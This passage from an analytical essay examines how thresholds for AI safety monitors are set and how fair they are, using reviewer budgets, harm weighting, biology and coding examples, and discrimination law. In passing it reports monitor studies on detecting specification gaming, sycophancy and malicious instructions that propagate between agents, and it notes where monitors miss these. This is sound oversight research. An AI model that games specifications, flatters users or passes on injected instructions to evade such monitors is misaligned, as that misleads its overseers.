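The hit rate improves by the same factor under both definitions. About three-quarters of the revised classifier's flags are correct under the first definition, but more than 99% fall on innocent people under the second. Anthropic's use of "false positive" varies. The system card defines it as a use that the classifier is not intended to block, so flagging the vaccine researcher does not count as one. The August announcement also applies the term to legitimate biology users whom the company had intentionally blocked at launch.

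Anthropic has some of the records it would need, because it keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. Reviewers could sample biology and cybersecurity requests from both sides of each cut-off. They could judge fairly reliably what each user asked for, but the user's aim would be much harder to judge because Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

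It is also unknown how often the classifiers miss what they should flag. Anthropic checked that the revised biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish a miss rate. For cybersecurity, it reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the top of the scale on a test set of harmful examples, but those examples may not resemble real attacks.

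### Differences that nobody chose

Other monitors treat subjects differently even though nobody decided that they should. Safety-Flag, which Hu made by combining seven benchmarks, covers content including harmful advice, jailbreaks, offensive dialogue, everyday moral judgements and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Hu gave all the models the same items and instructions. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2, a similar-sized model from another developer, flagged 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

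An operator who used Llama to monitor one product and OLMo to monitor another would therefore hold the two products to very different standards, even if the written rules were the same. Both are small models from 2024, and newer ones make less extreme errors. GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu included for reference, flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones.

A single model's errors also vary by subject. Even the more balanced models raised more false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous than on ordinary dialogue. Safety classifiers trained on one set of rules can also miss many harms outside it. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50% of harmful items overall and most of those in a benchmark that covers more types. Its developers chose the narrow scope, but an operator who assumes it covers everything will let through much more harmful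 content in some subjects than intended.

Thresholds can even depend on the layout of a question. Hu asked the models to answer A if an item should be flagged and B if it should not, then swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks. In four of the twelve combinations, all involving Gemma 2 or OLMo 2, the model switched from mainly raising false alarms to mainly missing harmful content, or the reverse. Two product teams that wrote their instructions to the same monitor in a different order could end up with different standards.

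Hu's rescaling method improves calibration but cannot correct these differences by itself, because it leaves every decision unchanged. It divides the log odds of a model's scores by a number fixed for that model (9 for Llama). A Llama score of 99% becomes about 62%, which is still above the 50% cut-off and leads to a flag. To change a model's decisions in one subject, an operator also has to move the cut-off for that subject.

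### Three kinds of misbehaviour

Monitors of AI agents and chat models also differ in which kinds of misbehaviour they notice. The test set that Yang and colleagues built, AutoMonitor-Bench, contains three kinds:

- *Safety and permission violations*, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request.
- *Sycophancy and bias*, in which a hint leads a model to give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without the hint.
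- *Specification gaming*, in which a model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the task.

Every example of misbehaviour is paired with a harmless response to the same task. Half the examples for each kind of task therefore show misbehaviour, so a monitor cannot score well by flagging examples based on their topic.

Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as monitors and found that they missed safety violations less often than any other kind, but also raised many false alarms about them. The monitors missed many cases of sycophancy but raised few false alarms about it. For specification gaming, both error rates were moderate and varied widely between models. When the researchers told monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that this requirement encourages monitors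 to read too much into suspicious phrases that are easy to quote. Requiring quotes helped little with sycophancy, where the signs are spread through the whole answer.

This pattern could arise if monitors apply a lower threshold to safety violations than to sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose a monitor misses 20% of safety violations and has a 40% false-alarm rate, but misses 60% of sycophantic answers and has a 10% false-alarm rate. In the bell-curve model used earlier, it separates good from bad behaviour about equally well in both categories, and nearly all the difference in error rates comes from the threshold. But the monitors in the study gave only yes-or-no verdicts, not scores, so it is hard to rule out that they are also worse at recognising sycophancy.

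Yang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be a better monitor. Training on insecure code reduced its miss rate on similar cases from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but the retrained model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophancy lowered the miss rate for almost every kind of misbehaviour, but only because the model now flagged most things, with false-alarm rates between 64% and 93%.

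Even after training on all 153,581 examples, the monitor missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. A developer who trains a monitor on the violations that are easiest to collect may therefore make it more likely to miss other kinds, and an average over all kinds of misbehaviour could hide the change.

### Cut-offs that fail on new traffic

A monitor's false-alarm rate can also change when an operator moves it to a new product. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set the cut-offs of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The same cut-offs flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a product with a million harmless requests a day, those rates would produce 20,000 to 36,000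 daily false alarms instead of the expected 10,000.

Raising the cut-offs to flag only 1% of the second collection would reduce the rate on WildChat to between 0.2% and 0.5%. No single cut-off gives both groups of users the same false-alarm rate. The rate drifts less from its target than in *Beyond AUROC*, where a 5% target became as much as 27%, perhaps because Karne set the cut-offs on thousands of real prompts, while *Beyond AUROC* used 200 curated ones.

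Karne's main finding is that monitors most easily catch the requests the model would refuse anyway, so their detection rates overstate how much protection they add.

The false-alarm rate of the agent monitor in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* changed even more between tasks. The monitor measures how much of an agent's reply overlaps with the documents the agent has read, in order to detect malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. A cut-off that had raised no false alarms flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of another's on new tasks. At the monitor's lower, standard cut-off, false alarms depended almost entirely on the task.

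| Harmless task | False alarms, GPT-6 Luna | False alarms, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a message | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Paraphrase a document | 2 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Quote a document | 37 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Reuse a template | 31 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

The users in the last two rows had explicitly asked for copied text. Sol reproduced it in full in 93 of 96 cases and Luna in 30, and the monitor flagged all of those replies. Sol therefore received more flags because it followed its instructions better. These two tasks made up half of the test, so the overall rates are a poor guide to ordinary email. But in an office that works mainly from templates, the monitor could flag most correct replies.

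Raising the cut-off was a poor remedy because the monitor then caught only one of 19 replies that actually spread instructions, down from 11. Overlap is the wrong evidence for tasks that require copying, so the monitor would need information about what the user had authorised.

### Differences with more than one explanation

The 85% fall in biology fallbacks is harder to attribute because it combines two changes. Anthropic reports that the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and Anthropic also decided to let more harmless requests through. Only the second change should add misses. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same labelled requests, adjust their cut-offs until both raise the same number of false alarms, and compare the misses.

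The cause of the drift in Karne's experiment is also unclear. English prompts made up 46% of the WildChat sample and 79% of the LMSYS sample, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers in place of personal details. Monitors may have reacted to the markers, the mix of languages or the subjects of the prompts. Some of the extra flags may have been correct, because Karne removed conversations already marked as toxic but did not have people check all the remaining prompts. Reviewing a few hundred flagged prompts from each sample would show how much of the gap comes from false alarms.

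## What do badly placed thresholds cost in missed catastrophes?

A threshold set too low in one category uses up reviewers' time while violations in another go undetected, and the loss is greatest if one of those violations is catastrophic. To place thresholds well, an operator needs to know how much harm each review is likely to prevent.

### The rule for a fixed budget

Suppose an operator has a fixed number of reviewer hours. For each case, let p be the probability of a violation, h the harm a review would prevent if the case is a violation, and c the hours the review takes. The review prevents ph units of harm on average, or ph/c per hour.

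Now suppose reviewers check cases worth 2 units per hour while they leave others worth 5. Moving one hour from the first kind to the second prevents three more units of harm at no extra cost. The operator can keep making such swaps until no unreviewed case is worth more per hour than a reviewed one. At that point a single value, λ, separates the two groups, and the rule is to review a case if:

ph/c ≥ λ

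λ depends on the size of the budget and falls as the operator hires more reviewers. A review can't be split, so the last case on the list may not fit into the remaining time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, point out that finding the exact optimum is then a knapsack problem, the standard problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a limited space. With thousands of short reviews, the simple ranking comes very close to the optimum.

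Rearranging the rule gives the effective threshold for each category:

p = λc/h

The threshold should be lower where the harm is greater, so equal thresholds are efficient only if the ratio of harm to reviewing time is the same in every task category. Equal hit rates are no better as a target. Police who care most about large drug finds follow the same logic when they accept a lower hit rate to make them.

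The rule counts only harm that the review prevents. A review prevents nothing if the damage is already done or if the model would have refused the request anyway, which Karne found was true of many of the requests that monitors catch most easily. Park and colleagues tested how much this matters on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. Reviewers could check 144. When answers were ranked by risk alone, nearly all of those selected were wrong, but only about 43 of the wrong answers could be corrected from the available evidence. When the ranking also included severity and ease of correction, nearly all were still wrong, and about 102 were correctable. The researchers assigned the ease scores themselves, by error type, so the gain could be smaller in practice. The second ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those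 tended to be hard to fix.

The benefit of review also depends on reviewers' skill. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports a simulation in which a classifier was right 92.7% of the time without review. Sending uncertain cases to reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised the figure to 93.6%, but reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. If reviewers recognise only half the violations in Swahili, a Swahili review prevents half as much harm as the formula would give if it ignored their skill.

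### Moving 400 reviews

Suppose the coding sessions just above the cut-off have a 2% chance of being violations, and the biology sessions just below it have a 0.1% chance. A coding violation does 1 unit of harm and a biology violation does 1,000. The operator can do 400 more reviews in one of the two fields.

| | 400 coding reviews | 400 biology reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a violation | 2% | 0.1% |
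| Harm per violation | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected hits | 8 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm prevented | 8 | 400 |

Moving these reviews from coding to biology lowers the share that find a violation from 2% to 0.1%, but prevents 50 times as much harm. An operator who used a 2% threshold in both fields would leave the biology sessions unreviewed and miss two biology violations for every five batches of this size.

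The choice depends on how much more harmful a biology violation is than a coding violation. The two options are equally good if it is 20 times as harmful, because catching 0.4 biology violations then prevents as much harm as catching 8 coding violations. That is also the ratio of the two probabilities, 2% to 0.1%. If a biology review took three times as long, the same hours would cover only 133 of them, and a biology violation would have to be 60 times as harmful for the options to be equally good.

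Moving 400 reviews from coding to biology is the better choice, but it will usually look like the worse one. There is a 67% chance that reviewers will find no biology violations, while the operator misses about eight coding violations that they would have caught. After ten batches, reviewers would probably have found only about four biology violations, and the operator would have missed about 80 in coding. A manager who judged reviewers by how many violations they found would soon move them back to coding.

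The same effect appears in real tax audit data. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* uses the IRS's random audits to simulate different ways of choosing about 1.1 million taxpayers to audit each year.

| Taxpayers ranked by | Audits that found little or nothing | Tax recovered | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of underpaying | 3.5% | $3.05 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Expected amount underpaid | 23.3% | $10.22 billion | $0.50 billion |

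Ranking by amount more than tripled the tax recovered, but it also sent far more auditors to people who owed little or nothing. It shifted audits from middle earners to high earners, who underpay by larger amounts.

The last column shows why c belongs in the formula. Audits in the top income group can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. When the researchers fixed the budget at $125 million and ranked taxpayers by return on cost, the audits fell almost entirely on people with low incomes. This was the efficient policy given those costs, but the IRS had partly chosen the costs. It audits many low earners by letter and treats a failure to reply as an admission. An AI company with few Swahili-speaking reviewers would similarly find Swahili reviews expensive, and following the formula would lead it to do fewer of them. Hiring more Swahili speakers might prevent more harm than following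 the formula with the existing staff.

### When the score is too high in one category

The rule requires true probabilities, and a monitor's scores may be wrong. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 sessions, and violations in coding and chemistry are equally harmful. Suppose also that the scores are accurate in coding but five times too high in chemistry.

| Sessions | Score | True probability | Violations |
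|---|---|---|---|
| 400 coding | 10% | 10% | 40 |
| 600 chemistry | 5% | 1% | 6 |
| 600 coding | 4% | 4% | 24 |

Reviewers who start with the highest scores check the first two rows and catch 46 violations. With accurate scores, they would check the first and third rows and catch 64. The error sends 600 reviews to chemistry, where they find 6 violations instead of the 24 they would have found in coding.

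Half of this mistake is easy to discover. Reviewers will notice that only 1% of the chemistry sessions are violations when the scores predicted 5%. But they will not learn about the 24 coding violations unless someone samples the sessions they skipped.

If a chemistry violation does more than four times as much harm as a coding violation, the 600 chemistry reviews were the right choice. The inflated scores then have much the same effect as deliberately giving chemistry more weight. Recalibrating the scores without accounting for harm could make the system less safe, so operators should do both together.

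Police decisions can be wasteful in a similar way. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that officers frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people they stopped. The officers could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks by concentrating on the people most likely to be armed.

### Review queues and automatic blocks

The budget rule applies when categories share a limited pool of reviewers. A surge of suspicious coding sessions then raises λ, which raises the threshold for biology even if nothing about biology has changed.

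Social media companies run queues of this kind. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes how automated systems remove clear violations and send uncertain posts to human reviewers. Some queues put the posts most likely to be violations first. Others multiply that probability by the number of recent views or by a forecast of future views, which is closer to the budget rule because a post does more harm if more people see it. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a system at Meta accounts for predicted views, predicted severity and review time.

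Meta also assigns reviewers to queues by skills such as language, so each language can have its own λ. If a language has few reviewers and many suspicious posts, only its most dangerous posts get reviewed, even though the same formula ranks posts in every language.

The timing of a review also matters. Gocmen and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, point out that a new video may spread widely or attract no further viewers. Reviewing it immediately may waste a review, while waiting briefly shows which videos are spreading. Their method gives less weight to the chance that a post becomes enormously popular, since reviewers can still step in later. In simulations with real YouTube viewing figures but invented violation probabilities, it prevented as much harm as existing methods with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. Waiting makes sense when a post does its damage gradually, but not when an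 AI agent is about to delete a database.

A monitor that blocks automatically has no queue. Blocking one more biology session does not leave a coding session unchecked, so the operator can set each threshold separately. The cost of a false alarm falls on the user instead. If a wrongly blocked session costs the user d, blocking prevents more harm than it does when ph is greater than (1 − p)d, which gives the threshold:

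p = d/(h + d)

If a wrongful block does a hundredth as much harm as a coding violation, the monitor should start blocking coding sessions when the probability of a violation reaches about 1%. If a biology violation does 1,000 times as much harm as a coding violation, the monitor should start blocking biology sessions at about 0.001%. In the bell-curve version of the running example, it would then block 19% of harmless biology sessions instead of 1%. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5 because misuse could be catastrophic.

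The result is just as sensitive to d. If a wrongful block in biology does 100 times as much damage as one in coding, perhaps because it delays medical research, the biology threshold rises back to its original 0.1%. Sending the user to a weaker model instead of refusing lowers d, but how much depends on whether the weaker model can do the job. An operator has an incentive to underestimate d because its accounts include reviewers' wasted hours but not users'.

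Many systems combine blocking and review. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the two thresholds for a medical test, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. In the terms used here, with c now measured in the same units as harm, passing a session costs ph, blocking it costs (1 − p)d and reviewing it costs c. Review is the cheapest option when:

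c/h < p < 1 − c/d

With c = 1, d = 10 and h = 100, the system should pass sessions with less than a 1% chance of a violation, block those above 90% and send the rest to a person. If h rises to 10,000, the lower threshold falls to 0.01%, but the upper one stays at 90%. Greater harm alone therefore justifies reviewing more sessions but not blocking more, as long as reviewers are accurate and act in time. If they sometimes miss violations or act too late, the upper threshold should fall too.

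### Screening without memory

One well-known result seems to contradict the advice to concentrate on the riskiest cases. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press considers a government looking for one terrorist among many travellers. The government can accurately estimate each person's probability of being the terrorist, but it screens people at random checkpoints and keeps no record of whom it has cleared. Press shows that screening people in proportion to their risk works no better than ignoring risk.

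The proof is short, and Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling* sets out each step. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the terrorist, and qᵢ the chance that any given screening falls on that person. If person i is the terrorist, finding them takes 1/qᵢ screenings on average. Over everyone who might be the terrorist, the average is:

p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + pₙ/qₙ

If screening is proportional to risk, each qᵢ equals pᵢ, so every term is 1 and the total is n. Uniform screening gives the same total, because each qᵢ is 1/n and the probabilities add up to 1. The total is smallest when moving a little screening from one person to another no longer changes it. This happens when pᵢ/qᵢ² is the same for everyone, so qᵢ must be proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Someone with nine times the average risk should be screened three times as often as someone with average risk.

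Suppose an AI company knows that one of 1,000 accounts belongs to an attacker, and that each of 100 high-risk accounts is nine times as likely to be the attacker's as each of the other 900. The attacker is then equally likely to be inside or outside the high-risk group.

| Method | Average checks if the attacker is in the high-risk group | If not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no memory | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
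| In proportion to risk, no memory | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| By square root of risk, no memory | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Highest risk first, with memory | about 50 | about 550 | about 300 |

Screening in proportion to risk finds a high-risk attacker quickly, but half of its checks go to the same 100 accounts, most of which it has already cleared. The square-root rule reduces this waste. Keeping a record of past checks eliminates it, and helps far more than changing the sampling rule. If the company never checked an account twice, even checking in random order would take only about 500 checks to find the attacker.

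Press's result applies to a monitor only in special cases, such as when a company spot-checks accounts but deletes the results for privacy reasons. It can also apply when users keep opening new accounts, so reviewers cannot tell whom they have already cleared. Most operators can store a list of reviewed sessions and have no reason to review the same session twice.

The unit of screening matters too. *The mathematics of profiling* (2012), a blog post about airport security, argues that a hijacker has to be caught on one particular flight, so security should screen tickets rather than people. Because no ticket goes through security twice, it concludes that the best policy is to screen the riskiest tickets. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that looks for violations in individual sessions. Each session is a new case with its own probability of a violation, even if last week's session was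 clean, so the budget rule applies to it.

Risk-based selection can reduce the number of inspections needed when no site is visited twice, as in checks of farms after an animal epidemic. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* estimates that inspectors would need to visit 184 farms chosen by risk, or 945 chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of detecting remaining disease. The figure of 184 assumes perfect estimates of risk, but selection by risk was still more efficient when inspectors knew the risk of only 20% of the farms.

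Press also considers screeners who sometimes fail to recognise the terrorist. If they succeed with probability sᵢ, the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of pᵢ/sᵢ, so people who are harder to recognise should face more checks. The budget rule implies that cases where review often fails should get fewer checks, because those checks prevent less harm. The rules differ because Press's screeners must keep going until they find one particular person, while an operator with limited hours can leave some cases unreviewed and spend the time where it prevents more harm.

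John Knowles, one of the economists behind the hit-rate test, told Scientific American's *Face Value* that earlier research tended to assume away the problem of screening the same people too often. *Face Value* also notes that even the square-root rule requires accurate probabilities, which are hard to get for something as rare as terrorism.

### Can invented harm figures justify any threshold?

The harm ratio of 1,000 in the biology example is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. Suppose reviewers check coding sessions with at least a 2% chance of being violations, and the operator wants an equally good return on biology reviews. This is how many of the 100,000 biology sessions in the bell-curve model would then qualify for review:

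| Harm ratio | Biology threshold | Biology sessions above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | about 14,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.00002% | about 63,000 |

Whoever chooses the harm ratio in effect chooses the threshold, and can then present it as the result of a calculation. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows a similar effect in an environmental monitoring case study. As the researchers raised the weight given to a miss from 1 to 500 times that of a review, the share of cases sent to reviewers rose from 1.7% to 44%, where it levelled off.

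American counterterrorism spending shows that this danger is real. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, found that domestic security spending had increased by more than $1 trillion in the decade after the September 2001 attacks. They argue that officials focused on worst cases and neglected their likelihood. Intelligence agencies had estimated that as many as 5,000 al Qaeda operatives were in the country, but Mueller and Stewart say events clearly proved this claim unjustified.

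An operator who refuses to estimate harm still makes an assumption about it. If reviews take equally long in coding and biology, using the same threshold for both amounts to assuming a harm ratio of 1, which is much harder to defend for biological weapons than a ratio of 1,000. It is better to make the decision depend as little as possible on a single figure.

One way to handle uncertainty about harm is to use a range of estimates. If experts estimate that a biology violation does anywhere from 200 to 50,000 times as much harm as a coding violation, every estimate is above the break-even ratio of 20, so the 400 reviews should go to biology whichever expert is right. The probabilities need ranges too. If the chance of a violation in the biology sessions could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.3%, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to 100, which is still below 200. The same range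 of harm would not settle whether to review 14,000 biology sessions or 63,000, so it supports moving some reviews to biology but not an unlimited number.

Another way is to start from the decision and ask how much harm would justify it. Mueller and Stewart use this break-even method for security measures in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*. They combine a measure's cost with ranges for the damage an attack would do and for how much the measure reduces the risk, then calculate how many attacks it would have to prevent to justify its cost. An article published by Nieman Watchdog applies the method to the extra $75 billion a year that American governments were spending on domestic security. To be justified, that spending would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, or more than four a day, which is implausible even without an exact estimate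 of the threat.

The method works equally well for automatic blocking. In the running example, keeping the lower of the two biology cut-offs means blocking about 880 more harmless sessions to stop two or three more violations. That is worthwhile if stopping one biology violation justifies about 350 wrongful blocks. Most people would probably accept that trade-off to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to stop a student from getting a model to write a banned type of homework essay. Publishing the break-even figure would let users and regulators judge the threshold without trusting the operator's estimate of harm. The operator should also have to use its harm figure consistently. A company that blocks students because a biology violation could be 1,000 times worse than a coding violation should apply the same ratio when it decides how many biology experts to hire as reviewers.

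Neither method helps if the probabilities are wrong and nobody checks them. A category that starts with a low risk estimate gets few reviews, so reviewers find few violations there, and the low estimate seems right. A minimum rate of random audits in every category prevents this. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) measured the benefit in a simulation with IRS data.

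| Choice of audits | Tax recovered | Error in estimated average underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment only | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| About 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the error by more than half. It also reduced the tax recovered by about 5%, though that drop could be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues also designed a method that samples from every level of risk and can guarantee a minimum sampling rate at each. It recovered $41.5 million with an average error of 0.4%, but its estimates varied much more between runs.

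Random tax audits burden honest people. In the simulation, 53% of random audits found little or nothing, compared with 37% of audits that targeted the largest predicted underpayments. Random audits of AI sessions need not interrupt anyone, but they require a person to read conversations that gave no cause for suspicion.

Audits with a large enough sample can correct an operator's estimate of how common violations are, but they provide almost no evidence of how much harm a violation would do. A sample of biology sessions cannot show how many people a weapon would have killed, so that evidence has to come from other sources, such as tests of how much a model would help an attacker. Anthropic reports that its own assessments found Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. This supports a high figure for h in biology, but does not show how many of the model's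 users are malicious.

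## When is a different threshold unfair?

Greater danger may justify a lower threshold for biology tasks, but the biology student in the running example can still ask why a programmer is allowed to continue when the evidence is the same. The answer depends on what an operator owes the people it monitors. Several standards of fairness are plausible, and a monitor that makes mistakes usually cannot meet them all.

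### What each standard offers

Equal effective thresholds treat people the same when the evidence is the same. A flag is a burden, and the argument for equal thresholds is that only evidence about a person's own session can justify it.

This standard still judges people partly by their group, because the probability of a violation depends on the group's base rate as well as the content. That helps biologists, because violations are rare in their field. But if violations were more common among Swahili speakers than English speakers, the monitor would flag Swahili speakers for milder content, including harmless users who have no control over what other Swahili speakers do.

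Equal false-alarm rates avoid this problem. Harmless users have done nothing wrong, so they can argue that the burden of catching others should fall on them equally, whatever their field or language. However, an operator could equalize the rates by interrupting more people in the group with fewer false alarms, which helps nobody. The test by Auerbach and colleagues excludes such changes, because a fairer rule counts as an improvement only if it is at least as accurate for both groups.

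Equal miss rates matter most to victims. If a monitor misses most hate speech in Arabic, Arabic speakers bear much of the harm, and they can reasonably ask for the same protection that English speakers get. The argument is weaker in biology because a biological weapon would threaten everybody, so biologists have no special complaint if the monitor misses more violations in their field.

An operator who adjusts thresholds for severity can also claim to treat people equally. The operator weighs false alarms against prevented harm at the same rate for everyone, and the thresholds differ only because the possible harms differ in severity.

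### Why the standards conflict

Suppose the operator leaves the coding cut-off alone and adjusts the biology cut-off to meet one standard at a time. The bell-curve model gives these results:

| Aim in biology | Effective threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as coding | 0.1% | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Same effective threshold as coding | 1% | 0.12% | 44% | 4.6% |
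| Same hit rate as coding | 1.8% | 0.06% | 51% | 7.4% |
| Adjusted for violations 1,000 times as harmful | 0.001% | 19% | 1% | 0.05% |

The conflict between equal hit rates and equal false-alarm rates does not depend on the bell curves. A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by (1 − m)/f, where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The odds before a flag are a tenth as high in biology as in coding, so equal hit rates require a multiplier ten times as large in biology. If the miss rate stays at 20% in both fields, the biology false-alarm rate has to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Only a more accurate monitor could achieve that, and harmless programmers would then be ten times as likely to be flagged as harmless biologists.

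If the false-alarm rate stays at 1% in both fields, a monitor that caught all ten biology violations would have a hit rate of only 1%. The coding hit rate would be that low only if the monitor missed about 90 of the 100 coding violations.

In the English and Swahili example, the base rates are equal but the monitor is less accurate in Swahili, so the other standards conflict. In English, the effective threshold is 1%, the false-alarm rate is 1% and the miss rate is 20%.

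| Aim in Swahili | Effective threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effective threshold as English | 1% | 1.5% | 57% |
| Same false-alarm rate as English | 1.4% | 1% | 63% |
| Same miss rate as English | 0.14% | 12% | 20% |

The monitor would have to interrupt about one in eight harmless Swahili sessions to protect Swahili speakers as well as it protects English speakers. Swahili speakers are worse off in some way in every row, so the operator cannot make this monitor fair to them by choosing a different cut-off.

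### Thresholds by subject and by person

A low threshold for a subject such as biology can be unfair to biologists, patients and students, but not to the subject itself, which has no interests. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that, after the launch of Claude Fable 5, researchers objected to the rerouting of their questions.

A threshold set by subject is easier to defend than one set by who the user is. Everyone who asks the same question gets the same treatment, and how strict the threshold is depends on how dangerous the answer could be. Under a threshold set by nationality or religion, people are treated according to what others in their group have done. Most people also lose little by avoiding a subject with a strict threshold, but nobody can easily change their nationality.

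The last point does not hold for professionals. A programmer who is curious about viruses can look elsewhere, but a virologist faces the strict threshold all day, so a rule about the subject works much like a rule about the profession. The virologist has a weaker complaint than someone flagged for their religion, because the danger does come from the work. But the virologist bears a large share of the burden of protecting everybody else, so the operator has a reason to reduce that burden or compensate for it.

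Subject can also correlate with group in less obvious ways. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of harmless sessions about infectious disease and 1% of all other harmless sessions, in both Swahili and English. If 20% of harmless Swahili sessions but only 5% of harmless English ones are about infectious disease, the overall false-alarm rates are 2.8% in Swahili and about 1.5% in English. The monitor flags harmless Swahili sessions nearly twice as often, even though it treats both languages identically within each subject.

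Whether that is unfair depends on why the operator is strict about infectious disease. If the danger justifies a 10% false-alarm rate and no available monitor does better, Swahili speakers are unlucky but not treated unfairly. They can fairly complain if the operator could have prevented as much harm with fewer false alarms but did not look for a way, or if it would never have accepted the same rate for its English-speaking customers.

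### Discrimination law

American courts use a similar test when a neutral policy harms one group more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. Auerbach and colleagues describe three steps. First, the complainant must show that the policy disproportionately harms a protected class, such as people of one race or religion. The defendant must then show that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose. Even a necessary policy is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

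Few users could bring such a case over a chatbot's monitor. As Auerbach and colleagues note, private companies may generally discriminate unless a law specifically forbids it. Such laws cover areas such as employment, housing, lending and federally funded programmes, and biologists and security researchers are not a protected class. The federal employment statute covers national origin but does not list language, although the two are often closely linked. A claim would be more plausible if a federally funded hospital used a monitor that blocked one ethnic group's questions more often, but the funding agency would normally have to pursue it.

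Enforcement has also weakened. Legal scholars Kim and Eisler report in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that a June 2026 Justice Department memo indicated that the Trump administration would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims. A later administration could reverse this policy.

Kim and Eisler nevertheless argue that disparate-impact law fits algorithms better than the human decisions it was designed for. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million workers sue together, because thousands of managers had made separate decisions and the workers had not identified a common practice. But in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court described an AI system for screening job applicants as a "unified policy". Anyone with access to an algorithm can also rerun it with one detail changed. Kim and Eisler conclude that plaintiffs' problem is a lack of data, and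 that better access to it should come before new law.

This applies well to monitors, because an operator could produce most of the figures in the tables above from its own records and a random audit. Kim and Eisler also emphasise that an algorithm applies the same criteria to every input. This consistency makes a disparity easier to prove, but it does not ensure equal treatment in the sense used here, since a single cut-off produced effective thresholds for coding and biology that differed by a factor of ten.

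An operator that tries to correct a disparity can run into legal trouble too. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, discusses *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of large racial disparities. The Supreme Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who sued. An operator that set separate cut-offs by race to equalise false alarms might face a similar challenge from users whose cut-off became stricter. Improving the monitor's accuracy for the group that gets more false alarms seems safer, because it need not make anyone else worse off.

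Removing race or language from a monitor's inputs would not solve the problem. The chapter cites research showing that race correlates so strongly with other data that an algorithm can reproduce disparities without it, and the text of a message in Swahili shows what language it is in. Among 75 bills introduced between January 2022 and September 2024, the most common way of addressing AI bias was to regulate results, by requiring companies to test, audit, report or adjust what their systems produce.

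### Language as a human right

International human rights law is more explicit about language. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) applies that law to content moderation by language models. Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to guarantee the covenant's rights without distinction of any kind, and lists language as an example. The covenant binds states, but United Nations principles give companies a responsibility to respect human rights.

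This framework covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice disproportionately burdens one group without objective justification. Whether a monitor's errors are justified depends on what else the operator could have done. A monitor with a high miss rate in Swahili may still protect Swahili speakers better than no monitor, so Wisniak's argument that known biases in training data and early tests already rule out such a justification for moderation by language models is too sweeping. However, Wisniak also quotes a US government warning that some groups could end up worse off than if nobody had used the system.

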